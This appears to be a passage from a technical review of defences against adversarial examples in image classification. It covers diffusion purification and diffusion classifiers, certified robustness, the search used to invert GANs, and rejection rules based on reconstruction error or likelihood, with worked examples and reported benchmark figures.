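Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, since added noise easily drowns out sharp changes to single pixels. The attack can change each pixel by any amount, as long as a measure of visible difference stays below a threshold. Against DiffPure with majority voting, it reduced accuracy to about 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the attacker works under a different limit. The weakness isn't unique to purification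 either, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.78 per cent when DiffPure's classifier had been adversarially trained.

*TARO* (2026) used this smooth attack on two standard diffusion purifiers and also got 0.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. It reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust, including against images made to fool DiffPure. Given what happened to earlier claims of this kind, independent researchers need to check the result.

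Even careful evaluations can stop an attack too soon. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web pages that AI agents view as images, using exact gradients and averaging over the noise. When the attack ran for longer on 20 of the pages, one purifier's accuracy fell by another 2.5 points and another's by 15. On a separate set of 10 pages, the attacker could change each pixel by half its full range, and the two purifiers still scored 30 and 35 per cent. An attack with that much freedom should nearly always succeed, so stronger attacks may exist.

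### Comparing denoising errors class by class

A diffusion model can also act as the classifier. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* and a paper by Clark and Jaini proposed this in 2023, mainly to classify images without training a classifier for the task. Chen and colleagues applied it to adversarial examples.

The method needs a diffusion model that takes a class label y as an extra input. It adds known noise to the image, asks the network to estimate the noise under each label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. The score for class y is

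S(y) = −(1/T) · Σₜ E[ wₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖² ],

where T is the number of noise levels, E is the average over noise draws, and wₜ is the weight for each level. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class y is exp(S(y)) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes.

Suppose the possible labels are cat and dog, all weights are 1, and the network makes these errors:

| Noise level | Error as "cat" | Error as "dog" |
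|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Medium | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| High | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Average | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The scores are −3.1 and −3.5, so the answer is cat, with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or 60 per cent. An attacker has to close a gap of 0.4 in the average error to change the answer. If the perturbation affected only the low noise level, it would have to shift the difference there by 1.2.

This is a close relative of classification by reconstruction. The estimated noise implies a clean image x̂, as in the single-pixel example, and rearranging the formula for xₜ gives

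‖ε̂ − ε‖² = (αₜ/σₜ²) · ‖x̂ − x‖².

A diffusion model's error in estimating the noise is a rescaled reconstruction error. The main difference from Analysis by Synthesis is that the diffusion model reconstructs the input from noisy copies of it instead of searching for the best latent code.

Chen and colleagues calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would keep 100 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, but their real model scored only 35.94 per cent. The ideal model has the lowest possible error on both the training and the test images, so it has effectively memorised the test images with their labels. The 100 per cent figure mostly shows that small perturbations don't move a photograph closer to images from other classes than to its own original.

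They improved it by adjusting the input before comparing the classes. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier takes five gradient steps to reduce the denoising error without using a label, and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. This moves the input towards images to which the model assigns a higher likelihood. The steps search over pixel values close to the input's instead of over latent codes.

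| Method on CIFAR-10 | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Small distortions of shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |

The 75.67 per cent figure comes from BPDA, the same kind of attack that overstated DiffPure's robustness. It is more trustworthy here because the adjustment changes each pixel only slightly, so BPDA's assumption is nearly correct. Chen and colleagues also tested a one-step version, which scored 69.92 per cent under BPDA and 69.53 per cent with exact gradients. They didn't have enough memory to run the exact attack on the five-step version. Kassis and colleagues tested purifiers, so their results don't settle whether the 75.67 per cent figure would hold.

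### What a certificate guarantees

All the accuracies so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label.

The usual method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

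R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The defender can only estimate p by sampling, so in practice the certificate uses a cautious lower estimate and has a small chance of being wrong.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, which makes p small. A diffusion model can help by denoising each copy first. Diffusion classifiers also suit the method well because their scores already average over noisy copies, which limits how quickly the scores can change. A 2024 follow-up by Chen and colleagues analyses the certified robustness of diffusion classifiers.

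A certificate guarantees that the label won't change, but not that it is correct. The guaranteed distance can also be short compared with ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. To certify against this attack with σ = 0.5, the classifier would need to give the same answer on more than 99.97 per cent of noisy copies. Kassis and colleagues left certified defences out of their tests, arguing that the guarantees cover only small L2 perturbations and require thousands of samples per image.

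### Shortcuts and unfamiliar conditions

Diffusion classifiers may also be less likely to rely on shortcuts, which can cause errors even without an attacker. An ordinary classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, for example, and then fail when a cow stands on a beach. If grass is enough to tell cows from other animals in the training set, training does little to make the classifier learn more. A generative classifier is trained to model the whole image, so it has to account for the cow as well as the grass.

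*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) ran a test of this kind on ImageNet. It compared a diffusion model trained only on that dataset with ordinary classifiers, on normal test images and on three collections that differ from the training data. Each label took 250 evaluations per image. The advantage that *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found is stronger evidence.

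Resistance to such changes doesn't imply resistance to an attacker, as the plain diffusion classifier's poor result at 8/255 shows.

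## Does the search find the best code? Local minima, restarts and starting points

The distance guarantee for classification by reconstruction assumes that the search finds the best code. Defense-GAN appeared more robust than it was, partly because its search was imperfect. A short search often fails. When Samangouei and colleagues gave Defense-GAN one random start and 100 steps, it classified only 70.35 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 99.66 per cent with twenty starts.

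### How a curved range creates local minima

With the toy generator G(z) = (z, z²), the squared error had a single minimum for the input (1, 0.5). The input (0.2, 1) lies between the two arms of the parabola, so the generator's range passes near it twice. The squared error for this input is (z − 0.2)² + (z² − 1)², and its gradient, 4z³ − 2z − 0.4, is zero at three codes.

| z | G(z) | squared error | |
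|---|---|---|---|
| −0.570 | (−0.570, 0.324) | 1.049 | local minimum |
| −0.222 | (−0.222, 0.049) | 1.082 | top of the hump between the minima |
| 0.791 | (0.791, 0.626) | 0.489 | best code |

If the steps are small, a search that starts below −0.222 ends in the local minimum, and one that starts above −0.222 finds the best code. When starting codes are drawn from a standard normal distribution, 41 per cent of runs end in the local minimum and give the input's distance from the range as 1.02 instead of the true 0.70.

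For any generator, the gradient of the squared error is

2Jᵀ(G(z) − x),

where J holds the derivative of each pixel with respect to each number in the code. The gradient is zero wherever the remaining mismatch is at right angles to the range. A flat range has one such point, but a curved one can have many, and every layer of a real generator can add more bends.

The second derivatives show which inputs are likely to cause trouble:

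H = 2JᵀJ + 2 Σᵢ (Gᵢ(z) − xᵢ) ∇²Gᵢ(z),

where the sum is over the pixels. The first term is never negative, so it pushes the objective towards a bowl shape. The second multiplies the generator's curvature by the mismatch, and can create humps. In the toy example, H was 12z² for the old input and is 12z² − 2 for the new one, which is negative for codes between −0.41 and 0.41.

If the generator can produce the input image exactly, the second term disappears at the correct code. The area around that code has no humps, though other minima may exist elsewhere. The curvature matters more the further the input is from the generator's range, so inverting a generator's own images is probably easier than inverting real photographs or attacked ones.

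### Recovery bounds that assume a good search

The best-known theory comes from compressed sensing, the problem of recovering an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, search for a code whose image would produce the same measurements. Let x be the true image, η the measurement noise and ẑ the code that the search returns. Let t be the amount by which the measurement error at ẑ exceeds the lowest error any code could achieve. For a generator built from ReLU layers, which replace negative numbers with zero, they prove that

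‖G(ẑ) − x‖ ≤ 6 · min ‖G(z) − x‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2t

with high probability. The number of random measurements this takes grows with the length of the code times the number of layers, and only logarithmically with the number of pixels.

A defence sees every pixel, so a simpler bound applies. Suppose the clean image is at distance r from the range and the attacker adds a perturbation δ. The attacked image is then at most r + ‖δ‖ from the range, and the search finds a point within r + ‖δ‖ + t of it. The clean image is a further ‖δ‖ away, so the reconstruction is within

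r + 2‖δ‖ + t

of the clean image. With r = 2, a perturbation of length 1.5 and t = 1, the limit is 6. The bound holds for any search, but it says nothing about how to make t small.

*Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Compressive Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) notes that the proof assumes someone can find a nearly optimal code, and that this may be hard in practice. *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* (2021) describes the 2017 paper's gradient descent as a heuristic with no convergence analysis.

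Bora and colleagues tested whether the search finds the best code by drawing random codes, generating an image from each and trying to recover the image from measurements. These images lie in the generator's range, so a perfect search with enough measurements would leave no error. The reconstructions were almost perfect with very few measurements, both for digits (codes of 20 numbers) and for faces (codes of 100).

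For real digits, with every pixel available, the average squared error was 0.005 per pixel, which is a distance of about 2 over all 784 pixels. For real faces, it was 0.020 per colour value, on a scale from −1 to 1. Bora and colleagues concluded that the generator's inability to produce real images causes most of the error, and that the search causes little of it.

This conclusion assumes that a search that succeeds on generated images also succeeds on real ones, and the formula for H gives a reason to doubt that. Each search kept the best of 10 runs of 1,000 steps for digits and the best of 2 runs of 500 steps for faces, so the result doesn't show how often a single run would have failed.

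### When is the search provably easy or hard?

Hand and Voroninski identified networks for which gradient descent reaches the best code. Their networks have random weights and are expansive, meaning each layer is sufficiently larger than the one before. A wide random layer has a similar effect on all directions in its input, which gives the objective a predictable shape. *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* calls the requirement that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution a strong assumption.

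Trained generators don't obviously meet either condition. Training makes the weights depend on each other, because together they encode strokes, sleeves or faces. The layer sizes are often wrong too. The first layer of Defense-GAN's digit generator outputs 4,096 numbers and the last outputs 784 pixels, so the network must shrink somewhere. The digit generator that Bora and colleagues used has two consecutive layers of 500 units. The search may still work on these networks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

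Lei and co-authors showed in 2019 that exact inversion is computationally hard in general. A small construction shows why. Take a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c", that must all be true. Build a network whose code has one number per variable, and give it this output for each variable z:

max(0, −z) + max(0, z) − 2 max(0, z − ½) + 2 max(0, z − 1).

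This is zero only when z is 0 or 1. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes another output, max(0, c − a − b). If every variable is 0 or 1, this output is zero exactly when the condition is true. A code that makes every output zero therefore solves the puzzle. No known method solves every large puzzle of this kind in a reasonable time, so none can quickly invert every network.

This is a worst case, and image generators aren't trained to encode logic puzzles. It rules out a search that always works quickly, but experiments are needed to find out how well the search works on a particular generator.

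### How much restarts help

Suppose one run finds the best code with probability p. If the runs are independent, all R of them fail with probability

(1 − p)ᴿ.

If each run independently succeeds with probability p = 0.3, ten runs all fail 2.8 per cent of the time, and 13 runs are needed to bring that below 1 per cent. With p = 0.1, ten runs all fail 35 per cent of the time, and 44 are needed.

Samangouei and colleagues measured how restarts affect Defense-GAN's accuracy. The table shows their results for a classifier trained on reconstructions, with 100 steps per start. The attack is black-box FGSM with ε = 0.3.

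| Starts | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.35% | 53.29% | 84.25% | 35.04% |
| 2 | 86.19% | 67.22% | 89.94% | 40.50% |
| 5 | 95.23% | 81.99% | 92.60% | 45.21% |
| 10 | 98.10% | 89.56% | 91.01% | 48.08% |
| 20 | 99.66% | 94.56% | not given | not given |

Extra starts greatly reduce the error on digits, but by less than the formula predicts. The search mislabels 29.65 per cent of clean digits with one start, 13.8 per cent with two and 4.8 per cent with five. If each run had a 29.65 per cent chance of failing on every digit, two starts would leave 8.8 per cent wrong and five would leave 0.2 per cent.

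This is probably because some digits are harder to invert than others. Suppose 30 per cent of digits are hard, and a single run fails 70 per cent of the time on a hard digit and 10 per cent of the time on an easy one. One, two, five and ten starts would then leave 28, 15, 5.0 and 0.8 per cent wrong. These figures are close to the measurements, although the measured figure for ten starts is higher, at 1.9 per cent. A few restarts fix most failures on easy images, so most of the remaining failures are on hard ones. The average success rate therefore overstates how reliable restarts are on hard images.

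Accuracy measures the search only indirectly, since a classifier can label a bad reconstruction correctly or a good one incorrectly. The measurements are also noisy, so differences of about a percentage point probably mean little. Two of the paper's tables report accuracy on clean digits for 10 starts of 100 steps, but one gives 98.10 per cent and the other 97.28. For a classifier trained on original pictures of clothing, accuracy even fell from 77.93 to 67.26 per cent when the number of starts rose from two to five.

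More starts seem to be a better use of computation than longer runs. With 2,000 steps in total, twenty starts of 100 steps scored 99.66 per cent on clean digits and 94.56 on attacked ones, while ten starts of 200 steps scored 98.60 and 92.10. With 500 steps in total, ten starts of 50 steps scored 85.16 per cent on attacked digits, against 81.99 for five starts of 100 steps. The advantage is less clear on clean digits, where they scored 95.67 and 95.23 per cent.

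When Alirezaei and Tasdizen classified clean digits with a conditional GAN, accuracy similarly rose with both the number of starts and the number of steps.

### Why a longer search can hurt

On attacked images, a longer search helps only up to a point. The next table uses the same attack and type of classifier, with 10 starts throughout.

| Steps per start | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, attacked |
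|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.73% | 79.55% | 80.37% | 40.40% |
| 50 | 95.67% | 85.16% | 86.76% | 44.12% |
| 100 | 97.28% | 89.53% | 91.01% | 48.08% |
| 200 | 98.60% | 92.10% | 91.45% | 51.19% |
| 400 | 98.69% | 93.32% | 94.90% | 51.26% |
| 800 | 99.34% | 93.19% | 95.88% | 55.20% |
| 1,600 | 99.63% | 90.81% | 96.40% | 53.35% |

Accuracy on attacked digits peaked at 93.32 per cent with 400 steps and fell to 90.81 per cent by 1,600, while accuracy on clean digits kept rising. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce part of the perturbation because it minimises the distance to the attacked image and has no access to the clean one.

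A linear generator shows how this can happen. Let G(z) = Az again, with the columns of A at right angles but no longer of equal length. A search that starts at z = 0 and takes L steps of size η reproduces a share

1 − (1 − 2ηs²)ᴸ

of whatever the input contains along a column of length s. Suppose 2ηs² is 0.1 for a long column. The search has then reproduced practically everything along that column after 100 steps. For a column a tenth as long, 2ηs² is 0.001, and the share is 10 per cent after 100 steps, 33 per cent after 400 and 80 per cent after 1,600.

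If the long columns produce the main shape of a digit and the short ones produce faint details, stopping the search early keeps the shape and leaves out most of the details, both real ones and those from the perturbation. This would explain both curves, since a longer search restores real details in a clean image but also restores the perturbation in an attacked one. The explanation holds only if the perturbation lies mostly along the short columns, and an attacker who knows the generator can put it along the long ones instead.

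The results for clothing are harder to interpret. The drop from 55.20 to 53.35 per cent is within the reported variation between runs. The accuracy on clean images also looks too high. At 1,600 steps, the projected images scored 96.40 per cent, while the best undefended classifier in the paper's main comparison scored 93.46. That comparison doesn't include the classifier used here, but projecting an image shouldn't add any information about its class.

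The best number of search steps depends on the input, so the defender must choose it without knowing which inputs will arrive. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps and restarts may be hard to tune without knowing the attack. This weakens the claim that projection works without assumptions about the attacker.

### Sampling many codes first

A defender can also generate images from many random codes, measure their errors and run gradient descent only from the best. Trying each starting point takes little compute, because it needs only one pass through the generator and no gradient.

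In Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), Schott and colleagues try 8,000 codes for each class, then take 50 steps from the best one with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. They say this generally gets very close to the global minimum, because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions.

Random sampling is much less likely to find a useful starting code as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each number in a code is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a useful starting code has to be within 0.5 of the best code in every number. If the best code isn't near the edge of that range, a random code is close enough in any one number half the time. With the eight numbers that ABS uses, the chance of being close enough in all of them is 1 in 256, so 8,000 samples include about 31 useful codes. With 20 numbers, the chance that any of the 8,000 is useful is under 1 per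 cent, and with 100 it is effectively zero.

Gradient descent doesn't need to start that close, which is why a few random restarts can work with long codes. But for large generators, sampling is a way to choose a slightly better starting point rather than a near-exhaustive search.

Wang and colleagues also sampled codes first, then refined the best with L-BFGS, a method that uses recent gradients to estimate curvature and choose better steps. With this search, their GANs reached 97.81 per cent accuracy on clean digits. For VAEs, they found starting from the encoder's guess worked better.

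### Starting from an encoder's guess

A GAN has no encoder, but the defender can train one afterwards. In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) train an encoder to recover codes from images. They use only images from the generator, so they know the correct code for each one. The loss penalises errors in the recovered code, differences beyond a set limit between the original image and the one generated from that code, and reconstructions that a discriminator can distinguish from the generator's ordinary output. At test time, the search starts from the encoder's estimate and needs no random restarts.

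Lin and colleagues offer a theorem that the encoder approximately inverts the generator, but their experiments are better evidence. The proof relies on an incorrect lower bound for the probability that two random codes are within a given distance of each other. For codes of 100 numbers, the bound puts the probability that two are identical above 99 per cent, when it should be zero. The conclusion could still hold with enough training codes that any new code is close to one of them, but the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the code.

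They compared three ways of inverting a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, then gave the reconstructions to a classifier.

| Method | Mean squared error | Accuracy on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 200 steps | 0.03 | 44% |
| Encoder only | 0.10 | 59% |
| Encoder, then 200 steps | 0.08 | 59% |

The ordinary search matched the pixels best but gave the classifier the least useful images. Lin and colleagues explain that squared error ignores what an image shows, so a close match need not look natural. The code with the smallest pixel error isn't necessarily the best for recognising the object, and a better search can't change that. Even 59 per cent is poor, given that their undefended classifier scored 95 per cent on the original images.

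The encoder improved the defence in some tests but not in others. With 1,000 steps from the encoder's guess, accuracy was 88 per cent on clean clothing images, compared with 81 for Defense-GAN, and 66 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 44. On images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.3, however, accuracy was 78 per cent for digits, compared with 83 for Defense-GAN, and 28 per cent for clothing, compared with 34. This is possibly because the encoder was trained only on clean generated images, so a heavily altered input may lead it to a bad starting code.

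AE-GAN+sr, which Huang, Tu and Xu also introduced in 2019, trains the encoder together with the generator. Alirezaei and Tasdizen say it achieves results comparable to Defense-GAN's with less computation, but also depends on gradient masking.

### Can an attacker choose the starting point?

An encoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes attacks that change an encoder's input so that the decoder produces an image of the attacker's choice. One group tested this on digits and house numbers and found it possible, but much harder than fooling a classifier.

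Further search doesn't necessarily correct a bad guess from the encoder. In the toy example with input (0.2, 1), an attacker who can push the encoder's guess down to −0.5 sends the search to the local minimum, and a search with only one start stays there. A defender could also run some random restarts and keep the result with the lowest reconstruction error. That error would then never be higher than with the restarts alone, but a lower error doesn't guarantee the right label.

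The encoder can also help the attacker directly. The more accurately it predicts the result of the search, the more useful it is to both attacker and defender. Lin and colleagues replaced the search with their encoder when calculating gradients for the attack, so the attacker could differentiate a network instead of hundreds of search steps. They then tested the resulting images on the real defences. Accuracy on clothing fell from 81 to 54 per cent for Defense-GAN and from 88 to 49 per cent for the version with the encoder. On digits, both fell only to 92 per cent.

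### Inverting larger generators

People use the same basic methods for StyleGAN, a family of GANs that produces realistic photographs. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) lists gradient search, a trained encoder and hybrids of the two, and notes that hybrids can give better codes.

That paper uses inversion for an attack. It finds the codes of two images from different classes and looks for an adversarial example between them. This works only if the classifier gives each reconstruction the same label as the original, as a projection defence also requires on clean images. Gradient search was unsuitable because it overfitted, finding codes that matched the images but were no good for further changes. An encoder called pSp worked. The overfitting is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, where the search also matched the pixels at the expense of something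 more useful.

Other models avoid the search. *Provable Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors via Langevin Dynamics* mentions a 2019 proposal to use invertible generators, which can calculate the exact code for any image. A deterministic diffusion model comes close, because each denoising step can run approximately backwards, from the image towards the starting noise. Both methods avoid local minima, but they lack the short code that makes inversion difficult and lets projection filter out the perturbation.

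The same 2021 paper keeps the search but uses Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. The noise can carry the search out of a shallow minimum without a complete restart.

### How search error weakens the guarantee

For classification by reconstruction, a failed search can directly cause a wrong answer. With a perfect search, no perturbation shorter than (d − r)/2 can change the label, where r is the distance from the input to the true class and d is the distance to the nearest wrong class. If the search may overestimate the distance to the true class by up to t, this bound falls to (d − r − t)/2.

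After a perturbation of length ε, the true class is at most r + ε away, so the search reports at most r + ε + t. Every wrong class is at least d − ε away. The search can't report less than the real distance, because it always measures the distance to an image that the generator actually produced. The label is therefore safe as long as

r + ε + t < d − ε, or ε < (d − r − t)/2.

With d = 6, r = 2 and t = 1, the guaranteed length falls from 2 to 1.5. If t reaches 4, the guarantee is gone, and the system could misclassify the image even without an attack.

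In practice, the defender also has to measure d with the same search, which may overestimate it. If that error is also at most t, the real d could be as low as the measured value minus t, and the safe length becomes

(d − r)/2 − t,

where d and r are now the measured distances. In the example, this leaves a length of 1. It matters for short guarantees like the average of 0.690 reported for ABS. By this formula, which leaves out the ABS penalty on unlikely codes, an error of 0.690 in each search would remove the guarantee entirely.

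The value of t also has to hold for the attacked image. A small error on clean test images isn't enough, because an attacker can look for inputs on which the search does badly. With random starts, t may have no firm limit, only a probability of staying below a given value. If all ten runs in a search fail together 2.8 per cent of the time, someone who submits the same image ten times has a 25 per cent chance of at least one failed search, although not every failure changes the label.

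Inverting generated images, as Bora and colleagues did, measures t directly, because the correct distance is zero. For real or attacked images, the defender can run many more restarts and see how far the error drops. A drop shows that the original search missed a better code, but one may still exist even if the error stays the same.

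## Does a poor reconstruction reveal a suspicious input? Rejection rules

A rejection rule needs a score that tends to be higher for suspicious inputs and a threshold above which the system declines to answer. Reconstruction error is the natural score because the search already computes it.

### Setting the threshold

Invert-and-Classify rejects an input if its reconstruction is at least a fixed distance from the input. Samangouei and colleagues proposed the same kind of test for Defense-GAN, using the squared error. The defender can set either threshold without examples of attacks, by running the search on ordinary images held back from training and choosing an error that only a small share of them exceed. With 1,000 such images and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the error that 950 of them do not exceed. The true false-alarm rate is then probably within about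 1.4 percentage points of 5 per cent.

The threshold should be set on images held back from the generator's training, because the generator may reconstruct its training images unusually well, which would make the threshold too strict for new images. The search settings must also match those used when classifying new inputs, since fewer restarts leave larger errors on the same images.

A lower threshold catches more suspicious inputs but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen suspicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

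### Digits mixed with other alphabets

An ROC curve does not measure whether the accepted inputs get the right label. Wang and colleagues therefore measured coverage, the share of inputs the system accepts, and risk, the error rate on those inputs. With a good confidence score, risk should fall towards zero as the threshold gets stricter and coverage shrinks.

Their ordinary network passed this test when every input was a digit. It could classify the MNIST test images without error if it rejected the 10 per cent it was least confident about. They then added 31,460 Omniglot characters, which made up 76 per cent of the mixed set, and counted any label given to one of them as an error. An ideal system would therefore label only the digits.

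The ordinary network's risk never fell below 6.1 per cent, the share of Omniglot characters among the images it labelled with the highest possible confidence. At that threshold it also rejected nearly half of the digits.

The classifiers that search one generator per digit used the distance to the best match from any class as their score. Their risk fell to zero as coverage shrank, but at higher coverage the ordinary network had lower risk because it was more accurate on digits.

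Wang and colleagues combined the two in a hybrid that uses the generators to reject suspicious inputs and the ordinary network to classify the rest. In this test, the hybrid's risk was at or below the ordinary network's at every level of coverage.

The hybrid should do much less against adversarial examples. The network receives the original image, so any perturbation that passes the check reaches it intact. Athalye and colleagues needed an average change of length 1.45 to fool an undefended digit classifier. If a clean digit is at distance 2 from the generator's range, and the change is at right angles to both the range and the existing mismatch, the distance rises to only

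√(2² + 1.45²) = 2.47.

A threshold that catches this change has to lie between 2 and 2.47, where it would probably reject many ordinary digits too.

The Omniglot result also depends on the generators reconstructing other alphabets poorly. Creswell and Bharath's generator could reproduce alphabets it hadn't been trained on, so a more flexible digit generator might reconstruct more of the characters well enough for them to avoid rejection.

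### Confidence that fades when no class fits

Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) scores each digit class by likelihood and uses its confidence to handle unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary confidence formula divides each class's value by the sum over all classes, so confidence depends only on the ratios between the values. An input that fits every class poorly can still get high confidence if it fits one class slightly better than the others.

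Schott and colleagues add a constant b to each class's value before dividing:

p(y | x) = (e^(αℓ_y) + b) / Σ_c (e^(αℓ_c) + b).

Here ℓ_c is the score of class c and α is a scaling factor. When every class fits badly, the exponentials are tiny compared with b, and the confidence in each of the ten digits approaches one tenth.

Suppose a clean digit has the value 1 for its true class and almost 0 for the other nine. Setting the constant b to 0.0125 makes the confidence 90 per cent. An unfamiliar image might have the value 0.001 for one class and 0.00001 for each of the others. The constant lowers the confidence for that image from 92 per cent to 11 per cent, barely above a random guess.

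Schott and colleagues chose the constant so that the median confidence on clean test images was 90 per cent. A rejection threshold of 90 per cent would therefore turn away half of the clean digits, so a practical threshold has to be lower.

To test the rule, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise a model's confidence in a fixed label to 90 per cent. This produced unrecognisable images that an ordinary network and the PGD-trained network both labelled confidently. ABS did not give confident answers to unfamiliar images. Adding the constant to ordinary networks didn't help, which suggests the scores from the generators made the difference. However, the search may have been harder to run against ABS, because they could only estimate its gradients.

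### Retinal scans without an attacker

Medical images are a more natural use for a rejection rule, because nobody is disguising diseased tissue to avoid detection. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) introduced AnoGAN in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*. They trained a GAN on a million small patches from retinal scans of 270 healthy eyes, then looked for patches that the GAN couldn't reproduce.

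For each new patch x, AnoGAN takes 500 gradient steps to find a code z, then calculates an anomaly score:

A(x) = (1 − λ) · Σ|x − G(z)| + λ · Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|.

The first sum is the total pixel difference. The second compares features f from a middle layer of the GAN's discriminator, which may respond to texture that a pixel difference misses. The weight λ was 0.1. The pixel differences also form a map of where the patch differs from healthy tissue, so a doctor can see why the patch was flagged.

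The test set had 8,192 patches from ten healthy and ten diseased cases, and a patch counted as abnormal if it contained any retinal fluid. AnoGAN's AUC was 0.89. A similarly trained autoencoder scored 0.73 because it tended to reconstruct the abnormalities too. The discriminator alone, without the search, scored 0.72.

At the best threshold, AnoGAN caught 73 per cent of the abnormal patches and raised false alarms on 11 per cent of the normal ones. Schlegl and colleagues picked that threshold from the ROC curve of the labelled test images, so the figures are slightly optimistic for someone who has only healthy scans. Some of the false alarms may have been correct detections, because the labels covered only fluid and AnoGAN also flagged bright spots that are another sign of disease.

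According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), later versions replaced the search with a trained encoder to save time.

### Adversarial images and failed searches

Samangouei and colleagues tested their threshold rule on every test image and its FGSM-altered version, for digits and clothing. They found it effective, especially with many search steps and restarts. Detection was difficult at low false-alarm rates when the perturbation was very small.

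The linear model of projection shows why the size of a perturbation matters. Suppose the generator has 100 latent dimensions and a clean digit has a squared error of 4, which is about the average that Bora and colleagues measured. If an FGSM perturbation behaves like random noise, about 87 per cent of its squared length lies outside the generator's range and adds to the error.

| ε | Greatest length of the change | Expected squared error |
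|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.84 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 65.6 |

At ε = 0.3 the error is 16 times as large as before, and almost any threshold will catch it. At ε = 0.03 the increase is probably smaller than the ordinary variation between digits. Samangouei and colleagues similarly write of their attacks that an attacker can trivially use a very large perturbation, and that a good attack succeeds with a small one.

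In the black-box tests on digits, projection worked well against small perturbations and less well against large ones. The rejection rule is better at catching large perturbations, so the two methods could complement each other. This holds only for attacks that ignore the generator, as the FGSM attacks in these tests did.

Restarts had a strong effect on the detection curves because a failed search on a clean image produces a large reconstruction error, as an attack does. Suppose the search ends in a bad local minimum for one clean digit in ten, leaving a squared error of 40. To keep false alarms below 10 per cent, the threshold has to be above 40. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.2 produces an expected error of about 31 in the same linear model, so the detector would miss it. With a reliable search, the defender could set the threshold at perhaps 10 and catch the attack.

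The defender should judge the search mainly by its worst results on clean images, because these push the rejection threshold up and averages hide them. A failed search on an attacked image doesn't cause this problem, since it only raises an error that should be high anyway.

### When a foreign image looks more likely

Another possible score is the likelihood that a generative model assigns to the input. Rejecting inputs with low likelihood goes back at least to Bishop in 1994. It seems sound, because the classifier's training set probably contained few images from regions where the generative model assigns very low likelihood.

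In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that using likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail completely. They used Glow, a flow model (an invertible network that calculates an exact likelihood), and reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image.

| Training set | Its own test images | Foreign images |
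|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, digits) |

In both cases, the model assigned higher likelihoods to the foreign images than to images of the kind it was trained on. The gap for CIFAR-10 is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 colour values, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so the gap wasn't caused by a few odd images. A rule that rejects low-likelihood images would therefore reject familiar images of dogs and lorries before foreign images of house numbers.

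Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal in VAEs and in PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel. They left out GANs because calculating a GAN's likelihood is an open problem. The reversal did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

A flow model's log-likelihood has two parts:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

The first part measures how ordinary the code z is under the prior. The second measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. For the CIFAR-10 model, the codes of house numbers were slightly less ordinary than those of CIFAR-10 images, as they should be, but the second part outweighed this. But the reversal remained in a version of Glow where the second part is the same for every image, so the second part can't be the whole cause. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the reversal in this version to the means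 and variances of the datasets and the curvature of the model.

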